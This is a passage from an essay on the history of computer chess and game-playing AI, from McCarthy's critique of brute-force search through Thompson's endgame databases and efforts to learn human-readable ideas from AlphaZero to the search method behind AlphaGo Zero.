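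The program then considers pushing the same pawn two squares. That move affects nothing on the list, so the program can reject it without any search. But it has to search a move that advances one of the pawns in front of the king, because that gives the king a way out. It also has to search any move by a White knight standing between White's queen and the square where the rook would land. Moving the knight seems unrelated to the king's safety, but it lets the queen take the rook.

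An ordinary engine loses little here, because it can rediscover a checkmate in one move almost at once, but longer refutations take more searching. If proving that a White move fails takes 20,000 positions, and 25 other moves fail for the same reason, a full-width program might examine another 500,000 positions to reject them all. A transposition table won't help much, since each of these moves leaves a slightly different position. The method of analogy would replace the repeated searches with 25 comparisons. McCarthy complained that the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves "millions of times apiece".

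The comparisons take time too, and a list that omits one condition can cause a blunder. On the 1991 conference panel recorded by Levinson and colleagues, Marsland said that the main task was to make the method worth the time it takes. He found it remarkable that in 15 years nobody had significantly improved it, or even tried a simple form of it in a serious program. Programmers left the method alone because they had a safer way to gain strength, not because it had failed in competition.

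McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, gives an example from Berliner's thesis in which a person can treat a great many moves as one. Most of the pawns are blocked, and Black's king has to stay close to an advanced White pawn to stop it from becoming a queen. White's king can therefore walk around the blocked pawns and capture one. It doesn't matter how Black's king moves in the meantime, as long as it stays within a set of eight squares. The plan takes up to ten moves, but a player can see that it works without going through them in order.

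Berliner used this position in 1974 to argue that programs needed a global strategy. In May 1989 McCarthy asked some entrants at the world computer championship to try it, and all their programs found the win by brute force in 3 to 20 seconds. The position suited them because only the kings and one pawn could move, so the same few positions kept recurring and transposition tables let the programs skip much of the search. McCarthy replied that a person would have found the problem no harder if White's king had started further away and needed 14 moves.

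McCarthy's variations on the position show why analogy is difficult. If each side has one more pawn at the edge of the board, the plan no longer works, although White can still win another way. Berliner had found that adding a different pair of pawns makes the game a draw. A program that had learned the plan would need to detect that the added pawns mattered, and McCarthy had no general method for that. He thought researchers first needed a mathematical theory of trees in which one branch stands for a whole set of moves.

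### Chess on a board four times as wide

Chess players often consider the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately and then ask how they affect each other, whereas chess programs consider only the whole board. To illustrate the difference, McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thought people would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, but programs "would be unable to search deeply".

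He didn't say what pieces the players would have. If they had four times as many, each with about as many moves as usual, there would be about 140 legal moves instead of 35. With perfect move ordering, the alpha-beta formula then gives these figures:

| | Ordinary board | Wide board, searched whole | Wide board, searched as four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 35 | 140 | 35 in each part |
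| Final positions in a 12-ply search | 3.7 billion | 15 trillion | 15 billion |
| Time at Deep Blue's average speed | Half a minute | 33 hours | 2 minutes |
| Depth reached in half a minute | 12 plies | 8 to 9 plies | About 11 plies |

Dividing the board into four parts reduces the computation for a 12-ply search by a factor of about a thousand, because the work in the parts adds up instead of multiplying. This estimate leaves out the work of determining how the parts interact, which may be most of the difficulty. A queen can cross from one part to another, and a player who answers a threat in one part loses a turn in the other three.

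The estimate supports McCarthy's point that partitioning would help, but wide chess would weaken an ordinary program less than he suggests. The program would lose three or four of its twelve plies of search depth. If wide chess behaved like the ordinary game, the self-play matches with Fritz imply that this would lower its rating by very roughly 300 to 600 points. That is a large drop, but the program would still look several moves ahead.

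Shogi, or Japanese chess, is a partial test of McCarthy's view. In a 1999 survey, the computer scientist Epstein put its number of legal moves per turn at 80 to 150 and reported that no shogi program had yet played as well as a strong amateur. That fits McCarthy's view. But in 2017 the program Ponanza beat a reigning shogi champion, Amahiko Sato, using alpha-beta search and an evaluation function that it had largely learned from data. So a large number of moves doesn't by itself make alpha-beta search fail. The test is only partial because shogi's board is 9 by 9 and its pieces can affect one another almost everywhere, so dividing the board up would help people much less than on McCarthy's wide board.

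McCarthy gave no evidence about how people would play wide chess, and he hadn't always believed that chess players partition the board. According to the published version of his 1989 talk, which the journal's editors wrote up and he checked, human players consider a chess position as a whole, and dividing the board is vital only in Go. Later Go programs would test the claim about Go.

### Did chess crowd out the rest of AI?

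McCarthy's complaint was mainly about research on chess. Ensmenger makes the much broader claim that minimax and deep search came to dominate AI research in the mid-twentieth century and overshadowed other problems and techniques. He points out that minimax was easy to program. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program, Microchess, into 1,024 bytes of memory. A minimax program was also hard to break by tinkering, and it played better on faster computers. This steady progress was especially welcome in the 1970s, when a critical British review, the Lighthill Report, led to cuts in AI funding.

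Ensmenger conflates minimax with full-width search. Minimax did not distinguish brute-force programs from selective ones, because selective programs such as Bernstein's and Mac Hack used it too. His explanation makes more sense if it refers to full-width search.

He also cites Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) as calling the rise of minimax AI's "fall from grace", but their abstract describes the fall of computer chess, from a prominent application of AI research to "a peripheral area". They blamed engineering that passed for science, effort spent on short-term gains, and results that had little use elsewhere, though they saw signs of a recovery. Brudno quotes a harsher remark by Donskoy from the same year, also about computer chess. Donskoy granted that searching every move had raised programs' ratings, but thought it might have done just as much harm to "the progress and credibility of computer-chess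 research".

The difference matters because a subject at the edge of AI in 1989 could hardly have crowded out the rest of the field. Other approaches were flourishing. Expert systems, which apply large collections of rules taken from specialists, were among the best-known products of AI in the 1970s and 1980s. One of them, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial infections. In his 1989 talk, McCarthy complained that it did this without any information about what a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital was, but agreed that the technology had become useful. From 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation used another, XCON, to work out which components a customer's computer needed. Ensmenger himself contrasts these systems, which relied on specialist knowledge, with chess programs. In the same decades, Jelinek's group was developing statistical speech recognition, and other researchers were working on robots and on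 formal logic for common-sense reasoning.

Chess doesn't seem to have taken much of the money either. Wilkins told the 1991 panel that computer chess's results were all the more significant "considering the lack of funding". According to Ensmenger, Kronrod eventually lost his job as director of his institute because physicists complained that he was wasting computer time. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) recalls persuading a manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to support a student's thesis on recognising patterns in chess positions. The manager asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support".

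When AI research contracted, the reasons usually had nothing to do with chess. McCarthy says that DARPA cancelled a robotics project in 1971 because nobody could promise quick results, and that IBM abandoned AI in 1959 after an internal power struggle and worries about its public image. He admits that a historian might correct his account of IBM. If it is roughly right, IBM's researchers did nothing they called AI for the next 24 years, a much larger loss to the field than a chess tournament could have caused.

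Ensmenger's claim is therefore much stronger as an account of computer chess, where the method of analogies went unused for 15 years and hardly anyone tried to build a strong program on different principles. Talented people who might have studied something more general may also have spent years speeding up move generators, but he doesn't say how many.

Some of the research McCarthy wanted did take place, even within chess, but it got little attention. In a 1968 thesis at Stanford, Barbara Huberman, later known as the computer scientist Barbara Liskov, wrote a program that could win three simple endgames, including king and rook against king. Chess books don't give a complete procedure for these endgames, but they explain how to tell when one position is better than another, for example when the rook confines the lone king to a smaller area. Her program looked for a move that would lead to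 a better position whatever the opponent did, and repeated this until checkmate. McCarthy thought that such comparisons were an important part of human intelligence, and that ordinary programs didn't make them because they scored each position separately. The history he was reviewing left out this work, along with that of Wilkins and several others, because it had nothing to do with tournaments.

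### Prizes and publicity

Tournaments rewarded a program for winning, whatever its method. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize, named after the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Deep Blue's builders won it in 1997. Ensmenger thinks the prize accelerated the narrow focus on machines that could defeat people. The prize can't have started that focus, because Northwestern's programmers had already switched to full-width search in 1973.

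McCarthy objected that chess as a sport produced little written science. In his 1989 draft, he wrote that the sport and the small but profitable business of selling chess machines both encouraged people to keep their improvements obscure, if not secret. People also learned less from the published games than they could have, because commentators analysed them as if two people had been playing. A program can record exactly which lines it examined and how long it spent on each, and McCarthy criticised the history he reviewed for making almost no use of such records.

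Publicity was a further motive for a large company. McCarthy suspected that computer chess was easier to justify as publicity than as research. He had written in 1989 that people attack anything to do with chess as frivolous unless publicity is the aim, "because most publicity is frivolous". IBM spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue, and the 1997 match paid the winner $700,000 and the loser $400,000. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that many people took his defeat as a symbol of humanity's submission to the computer, while players and programmers had a more nuanced view.

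IBM then took Deep Blue apart. By Ensmenger's count, it had played six games against one opponent, too few for a rating. He adds that IBM never revealed how it worked to the satisfaction of other researchers. That is somewhat unfair, since the builders published a detailed account in 2001, but the account didn't let researchers experiment with the machine. If Deep Blue had still been running, they could have switched off its extensions, simplified its evaluation function or cut its speed, and measured how much each contributed to its play. It could also have played other grandmasters, who might have found weaknesses that Kasparov missed.

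### What chess gave to AI

The 1991 panel met to defend chess as well as to criticise it. Schaeffer credited chess research with three important contributions. It had shown how far simple brute force could go, produced search methods that worked elsewhere (iterative deepening in particular), and shown that the standard AI tools of the time were too slow. But he wasn't sure the results justified the effort.

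Wilkins's "Chess Was Good for AI Research" also lists search methods, and adds the enumeration of positions in databases, research on chunking, and ways of measuring how useful a piece of information is. He had built PARADISE, one of the main alternatives to brute force, so he had less reason than most to praise the tournament programmers.

Several of these contributions had clear uses outside competitive chess. In 1985 Richard Korf applied iterative deepening to single-player puzzles, such as sliding fifteen numbered tiles into order. Chess programmers' databases also corrected the textbooks. Brudno describes how working backwards from checkmate settled the endgame of two bishops against a knight, some positions of which experts had thought were draws. The side with the bishops wins, though it may need more than the fifty moves the rules allow without a capture or a pawn move. Schaeffer's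 team later used the same kind of backward analysis in its proof about checkers.

Chess also gave researchers an objective measure of progress. Wilkins said that in work on understanding language, it could be hard to tell whether the latest thesis improved on earlier ones. A chess programmer could find out by playing some games. This scientific advantage came from the same ratings and tournaments that critics blamed for narrowing the field. But the ratings measured only playing strength, so they couldn't show whether a program's method would be useful for another problem.

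The discovery about brute force seems the most important of these contributions, and it depended on pursuing playing strength. Most of the founders expected that playing very well would require something like human judgement. Showing that they were wrong took machines that played complete games against the best opponents available, not just a few clever programs that solved selected problems. Treating chess as a fruit fly, as McCarthy wanted, might have produced better theories of planning, but it would probably have left this mistake uncorrected for longer.

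It is also uncertain how much researchers would have learned from the abandoned methods. McCarthy wrote that they would have learned a great deal. But Botvinnik worked on a selective program for many years, and according to Brudno, a colleague remembered his frustration when it pursued a deep weakness in the opponent's position and missed a checkmate in two moves. After the team added a special case, the program failed to take an undefended piece. Human expertise was more fully developed in chess than in any other game, yet Botvinnik, a world champion, couldn't put enough of it into his program.

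### Changing the contest

Geneticists learned more from the fruit fly when they brought wild varieties into the laboratory and began to study whole populations. Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess had "no such second act". Several people had tried to give it one by changing what the contests rewarded.

McCarthy wanted to reward efficiency. In 1989 he proposed contests on critical positions chosen by the judges or the entrants. The program that found the answer after examining the fewest positions would win. In 1997 he called for tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical personal computers. He was confident that programs could play at championship level with far less computing than Deep Blue used, and had predicted that search could become thousands or even millions of times more efficient.

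Organisers adopted only part of this proposal. From 2010, some leading computer tournaments ran all the programs on identical machines, so no one could win by having a faster computer. But the machines were powerful, and the strongest player still won. McCarthy's forecast was nevertheless largely accurate, as Hippke's experiment with a slowed-down Stockfish showed. Much of the saving in computation came from more accurate evaluation and from safer forms of forward pruning. Programmers had recovered forward pruning, one of McCarthy's three mechanisms, by testing small changes over huge numbers of games. They had no general method for the other two, reasoning by analogy and dividing up a board.

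Others wanted a different game. In his preface to the 1990 collection on computer chess, Thompson reported the hope that Go would become the fruit fly of AI "where chess has failed". Wilkins agreed that Go was better, but he preferred a contest in games that the programs had never seen, an idea he credited largely to Barney Pell. At the start of a match, each program would receive a formal description of how the pieces moved and captured, where they began and what counted as winning, and would then play a fairly long series of games under time limits. Programmers couldn't tune an evaluation function or a quiescence search in advance, so Wilkins expected brute force to be at a disadvantage and learning to become essential.

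In the early 1990s, Pell built Metagamer, a program for chess-like games of this sort. Epstein's program Hoyle took a similar approach to a wider range of board games. It started each game as a novice that knew the rules and what kinds of things were worth learning, such as good openings. By 1999 it had learned to play 18 games expertly while competing at them. Most were traditional games from anthropology books. Even the largest had only a few billion positions, so Hoyle's success is little evidence of how it would do at games as large as chess.

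Wilkins's proposal became a regular event in 2005, when the main American AI conference began hosting a general game playing competition. Programs received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a logical language and had a short time to prepare. The first two winners worked out evaluation functions from the rules, which was close to what Wilkins had in mind. Then CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 with Monte Carlo tree search. It judged moves by the results of sample games, so it needed neither an evaluation function nor time to tune one. CadiaPlayer was far more general than Deep Blue and more selective about what it examined, but it still got most of its strength from playing through a great many possibilities.

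## Can people learn from a machine that cannot explain its moves?

In 1977 Ken Thompson took a program to a computing congress in Toronto that could defend perfectly with a king and rook against a king and queen. Chess players considered this endgame a reliable win for the queen. Two international masters, Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day, repeatedly tried and failed to beat the program. They wanted to know the main ideas behind its defence, but could not learn them from Thompson or the program, because the program contained only a table of about four million positions and how to play each one. Van Emden and Vellino quote this account, by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

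### A table built backwards

Thompson's method starts from positions in which the queen's side has already won, by giving checkmate or safely taking the rook. The computer marks these, then marks every position from which the queen's side can reach one of them in a single move. Next it looks at positions with the rook's side to move, and marks those where every legal move leads to a position it has already marked. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing new. If n is the number of moves the queen's side still needs, then

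n = 1 + the smallest n it can reach, with the queen's side to move;

n = the largest n the defender can reach, with the rook's side to move.

This is minimax carried all the way to the end, with the defender delaying the loss as long as possible.

*Play Chess with God* (Cox, 2008) explains that the method is practical because it goes through positions, not sequences of moves. If each side had only five moves to choose from at each turn, ten full moves would produce about 95 trillion sequences. There are only 462 ways to place the two kings once mirror images and rotations are removed, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Thompson's Databases*. Multiplying by 64 squares for the queen, 64 for the rook and two for the side to move gives about 3.8 million positions.

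ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes other strong players failing in the same way at a tournament in New Jersey. In 1978 Walter Browne, a US champion, bet that he could win within fifty moves from a position that perfect play wins in 31, and he lost. He studied the endgame and tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. A table without explanations had shown him that he didn't know the endgame, and he had learned just enough to win.

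Later databases produced play that nobody could follow. Thompson found a six-piece endgame, rook and knight against two knights, in which the win takes 262 moves. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch writer and chess player, compared playing through the moves to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian". He thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner would.

### The human window

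Michie thought people could follow a program only if they could both understand it and carry it out themselves. Anyone could use Thompson's table by looking up moves, as in a telephone directory, but people can't understand it because the entries give no reasons for the moves. The logic of a program that contains only the rules of chess and a full search is easy to understand, but nobody can work through the search in their head.

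Some programs fall between these extremes, using some memory and some calculation. Michie used the term "human window" for the part of this range where people can both understand and execute the method. One way to get there is to divide the endgame into stages, such as first driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only to the end of the current stage. With five moves per position and no pruning, a search of 30 plies has about 10^21 final positions, while three searches of ten plies have about 29 million in total. The stages also give a person something to aim for.

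Michie had practical reasons to care about this. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a rolling mill and kept its operators to supervise the computer, which they could override. The operators couldn't understand what it was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they needed to.

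Van Emden and Vellino argue that efficiency also favours programs in the middle of the range, because extreme savings in either memory or calculation require a great deal of the other. But a program can balance the two and still be unreadable. Compressing Thompson's table, for example, would save memory and add some calculation without making any move easier to understand.

### From a database to rules

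Perhaps someone could extract readable rules from a table that is correct but unreadable. One method is to collect all the positions with the same best move and look for features they share. A rule that tests for those features can then replace thousands of entries.

Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, tried something similar around 1980 with king and rook against king and knight. His program ID3 built decision trees, which use a series of questions about a position to determine whether the knight's side will lose within a few plies. The trees were accurate and much smaller than the database, but chess experts couldn't follow them. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, then had a chess master divide a different endgame into smaller questions before the program learned to answer each one. The correct answers still came from the database, but experts could read the resulting rules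 because the chess master had supplied the concepts.

Michie and Ivan Bratko also tested whether a person could master an endgame by studying a database. They chose two bishops against a knight, for which Thompson's database contained a way to break up a defensive arrangement that players had trusted since 1851. The longest wins take 66 moves. They tested John Roycroft, an endgame specialist who had advised Thompson, against the database's perfect defence before he had access to the database and again afterwards. By most accounts he still had not mastered the endgame. One person's results can't establish a limit on what people can learn, but few people were better prepared than Roycroft to learn from the database.

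### Familiar ideas inside AlphaZero

Modern engines don't store an answer for every position, so they must have learned something more general. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing itself, without training on any human games. It combines search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the game's result. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in this network.

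They began with concepts that a conventional program can calculate, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. They showed the network about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity z in one of its layers, a long list of numbers. They then fitted a simple formula,

estimated concept = w · z + b,

where w gives each number a weight and b is a constant. If the formula also works on new positions, the information is present in that layer in an easily readable form. McGrath and colleagues repeated this for each layer and for versions of the network saved during training.

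Many human concepts became readable in this way, most of them after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network first learned the value of the pieces, and later gave weight to king safety and mobility. When the researchers approximated its evaluations using piece counts alone, the pieces' relative values were close to those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between successive versions of the program before seeing these results. He also thought it first learned what pieces were worth and then improved at attacking and defending kings.

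But AlphaZero's play developed differently from human chess. People at first nearly always opened with the king's pawn and gradually tried other first moves, whereas AlphaZero started with all moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. In one well-known opening, AlphaZero came to strongly favour one main defence in two of its four training runs and another in the other two. Today's grandmasters consider these defences about equally good.

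The formulas show that the information is present in the network, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. They can also detect only concepts that people have already defined. Most human concepts were as easy to read halfway through the network as in any later layer, and most of the patterns the researchers found in those later layers remain unexplained.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Grandmasters already understand king safety, so finding that concept inside AlphaZero doesn't teach them anything new about chess. But a player can gain from an engine in three ways. The player can copy a good move, which helps if the same position comes up again, or learn an idea, which can help in positions the player has never seen. An engine can also measure how good the player's own decisions were, even if it teaches the player nothing.

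Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach new ideas. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. In the simplest case, they looked for a v that satisfied

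v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible. They reversed the inequality for ideas about preventing something. Other positions that met the same conditions then served as examples of the idea.

Most of these directions were useless. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the example positions, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then kept only those they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than two in a hundred. This second filter is a reasonable test of whether an idea is unusual in human play, but it can't show that no person has ever thought of it.

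The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) names the students as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four ideas, with about four puzzles per idea at each stage. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines, but without verbal explanations or labels showing which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

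| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The reason for the detour becomes clear only in a later line where White gives up the queen. White stands better in that line because the advanced pawn leaves the black king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained how the advanced pawn would help White attack. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that idea before the teaching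 and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

Another idea, taking space on the board instead of winning back lost material, didn't transfer. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an example before being taught the idea, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

The overall improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak. Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.3. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

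The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The first puzzles may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They had included a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much more from examples of an idea than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Giving some grandmasters random positions would have tested whether people also learn more from the examples.

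Even if players really did get better at these puzzles, they might not win more games. AlphaZero searches for the best move against perfect replies, while people often prefer a move that is simpler, safer, or harder for a human opponent to answer.

### Learning by watching

A larger experiment with a much easier task tested whether people keep a machine's idea after the machine is gone. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) paid 1,155 people to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this strategy.

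The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three members of the first generation were programs that had learned the best strategy. Players in later generations saw the average scores of some players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was new, so memorising a route did not help.

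Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy. In the groups that began with machines, people in the next generation always learned it, and nine of the 15 groups kept it through every later generation. In each generation of these groups, about 30% to 50% of the people also described the strategy in writing, although the machines had never put it into words.

The evidence that people can learn a general idea just by watching a machine's moves is much stronger here than in the grandmaster study. But Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that the idea would be hard to discover and easy to learn. "Accept losses early" can be stated in one sentence, whereas Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions of AlphaZero's ideas may be incomplete.

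### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from real competition. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and comparable programs soon became available to everyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. For each move, a strong program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision.

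Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues say that AI "may have improved" human play, since a change over time could have other causes.

A comparison of Korean Go players strengthens the case that people can learn from AI. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study in which players in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so access might not explain the whole difference.

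It is harder to tell whether the professionals were copying moves or learning ideas. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that people's moves have matched those of a strong program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying and preserving the machine's solutions. Even when a player makes a move that no person had played before, they may have memorised it from a program. But *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) finds that people seem to make better decisions after observing an AI's reasoning processes. A Go program that displays the replies it expects and the winning chances of alternative moves gives a player evidence about why a move is good, but the player still has to work out the explanation.

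### Engines as measuring instruments

Bilalić and colleagues measured chess players in much the same way, comparing 11.6 million decisions by elite players with the choices of the best available engines. The decisions improved fairly steadily over about four decades, with no sudden jump for most players. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players by 2021, when the data end.

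Magnus Carlsen nevertheless said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". Both can be true, because a player can change style without making better decisions on average.

The contrast with Go is probably due largely to the engines players had before. Chess professionals had been training with superhuman programs for over a decade when AlphaZero appeared, so they already had very good programs to learn from. Go professionals had never had a program stronger than themselves until the new engines arrived. Earlier evidence from chess fits this explanation. In the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly could not, although the two countries differed in many other ways.

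Engines let researchers compare players from different decades on a single scale, which ratings can't do reliably because they depend on the opponents of the time. But the scale favours people who have studied with engines. A player who memorises twenty opening moves from an engine will score very well on those moves without necessarily understanding any of them. An endgame database is a fairer standard, since its results are proved, but it covers only positions with a few pieces.

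## Did programs that teach themselves bring insight back?

AlphaZero's method came from Go, where the usual chess design had never worked well. In chess, it beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It had learned by playing itself which moves were promising, so in one sense it achieved what Shannon had wanted from selective search. But the learning took an enormous amount of computing, and people disagree about whether AlphaZero was a return of insight or another victory for brute force.

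### Why the chess design failed at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists about 250 legal moves per position and 150 plies per game for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search that reaches twelve plies in chess would reach only about seven in Go with the same effort.

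Seven plies might have been enough if a program could tell who was ahead in the positions it reached. A chess program can estimate this fairly well by counting pieces. But all Go stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not become clear for dozens of moves. Nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go, so searching deeper mostly produced more positions that the program couldn't evaluate.

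From 2006, programmers got around this with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by the results of quick, partly random games. Plaat recalls how much the method shocked researchers who had learned to search every move. Go programs became much stronger, but then stayed at about strong amateur level for years.

### A network that suggests and a search that corrects

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this kind of search. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, and a value network estimated who would win. The policy network learned from 30 million positions in games on an internet Go server. It predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then improved a copy of it through self-play. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

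AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015, and Lee Sedol by four games to one the following March. Silver and colleagues say AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used one network for both jobs and did without human games or random playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), give the rule that guides its search. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

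Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

P(a) is the probability the network gave the move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. Q(a) is the network's average estimate for the positions that followed, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term favours moves to which the network gave a high probability, but it shrinks as the search tries them, so a move needs good results to keep being chosen.

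Suppose c is 1 and the search has divided 100 visits among three moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 10/80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 10/20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.10 × 10/3 = 0.333 | 0.033 |

A has the best average so far, but the search tries B next because it has explored B much less. It continues down the tree by the same rule until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. If the estimate is −0.75, B's average falls to 0.01 and its total to about 0.15, so the search goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

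The search also provides the network's training data. In this example the network had suggested the three moves in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, but the search divided its first 100 visits 79, 19 and 2. Training moves the network's suggestions towards the search's proportions, π, and its estimate of the position, v, towards the game's actual result, z. It does this by reducing

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a),

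plus a small penalty for large weights. The improved network then guides a better search, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The way AlphaGo Zero judged which moves were promising was evidently more than a refined version of a professional's judgment.

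### Fewer positions, more arithmetic

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that it searched 60,000 positions a second in chess, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest, a lead of about 50 Elo points. It also won a match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, searching about a ten-thousandth as many positions. Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach to searching" and credit the idea to Shannon.

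Counting positions greatly understates how much computation AlphaZero used. It ran its whole network to evaluate each position, which takes more than a billion multiplications for a network of this type and size. If Stockfish's 44 processor cores ran at about three billion cycles a second, it used about 2,200 cycles per position. On these rough figures, AlphaZero did hundreds of times as much arithmetic per second as Stockfish, on chips designed for that kind of calculation.

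Training took much more computation than playing. DeepMind used 5,000 of these chips to generate the self-play games for chess in about nine hours. The machine that played the match had four, and would have needed about fifteen months to generate the same games.

AlphaZero was also much less selective than a person. In three minutes it could examine about 11 million positions, which is about one two-thousandth of Deep Blue's total but nearly 200,000 times as many as Gobet's masters mentioned before choosing a move.

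### Did Go require partitioning?

In his 1997 review for Science, McCarthy wrote that Go programs were weak because nobody knew how to make computers divide the board into parts effectively. He called this division "absolutely necessary for Go".

McCarthy was largely right that a Go program would have to be selective. AlphaGo Zero never rules out a legal move, but its search explores most of them little or not at all. He was wrong to think that programmers would have to work out how to divide the board into parts. AlphaGo Zero's network takes the whole board as input, and DeepMind's list of the knowledge it built into the program includes the rules, the scoring, the grid and its symmetries, but nothing about dividing up a position.

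The network may still have learned to treat parts of the board separately. It was convolutional, meaning each layer combines information from neighbouring points and uses the same weights everywhere. This makes local patterns easy to learn, while connections between distant points have to build up over many layers. That might explain why AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and that human beginners learn early. So strong Go may still depend on some form of partitioning, but people didn't have to understand it before they could build a strong program.

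### Kasparov's reading and Sutton's

In 2018 Kasparov argued that AlphaZero had made chess useful for studying cognition again. He recalled that early programs that imitated people had been weak, and that AI researchers were dismayed when minimax and faster chips succeeded without any profound new idea. AlphaZero, by contrast, had learned chess for itself, including the values of the pieces. It prioritized active pieces over extra material, and he was pleased that its style resembled his own.

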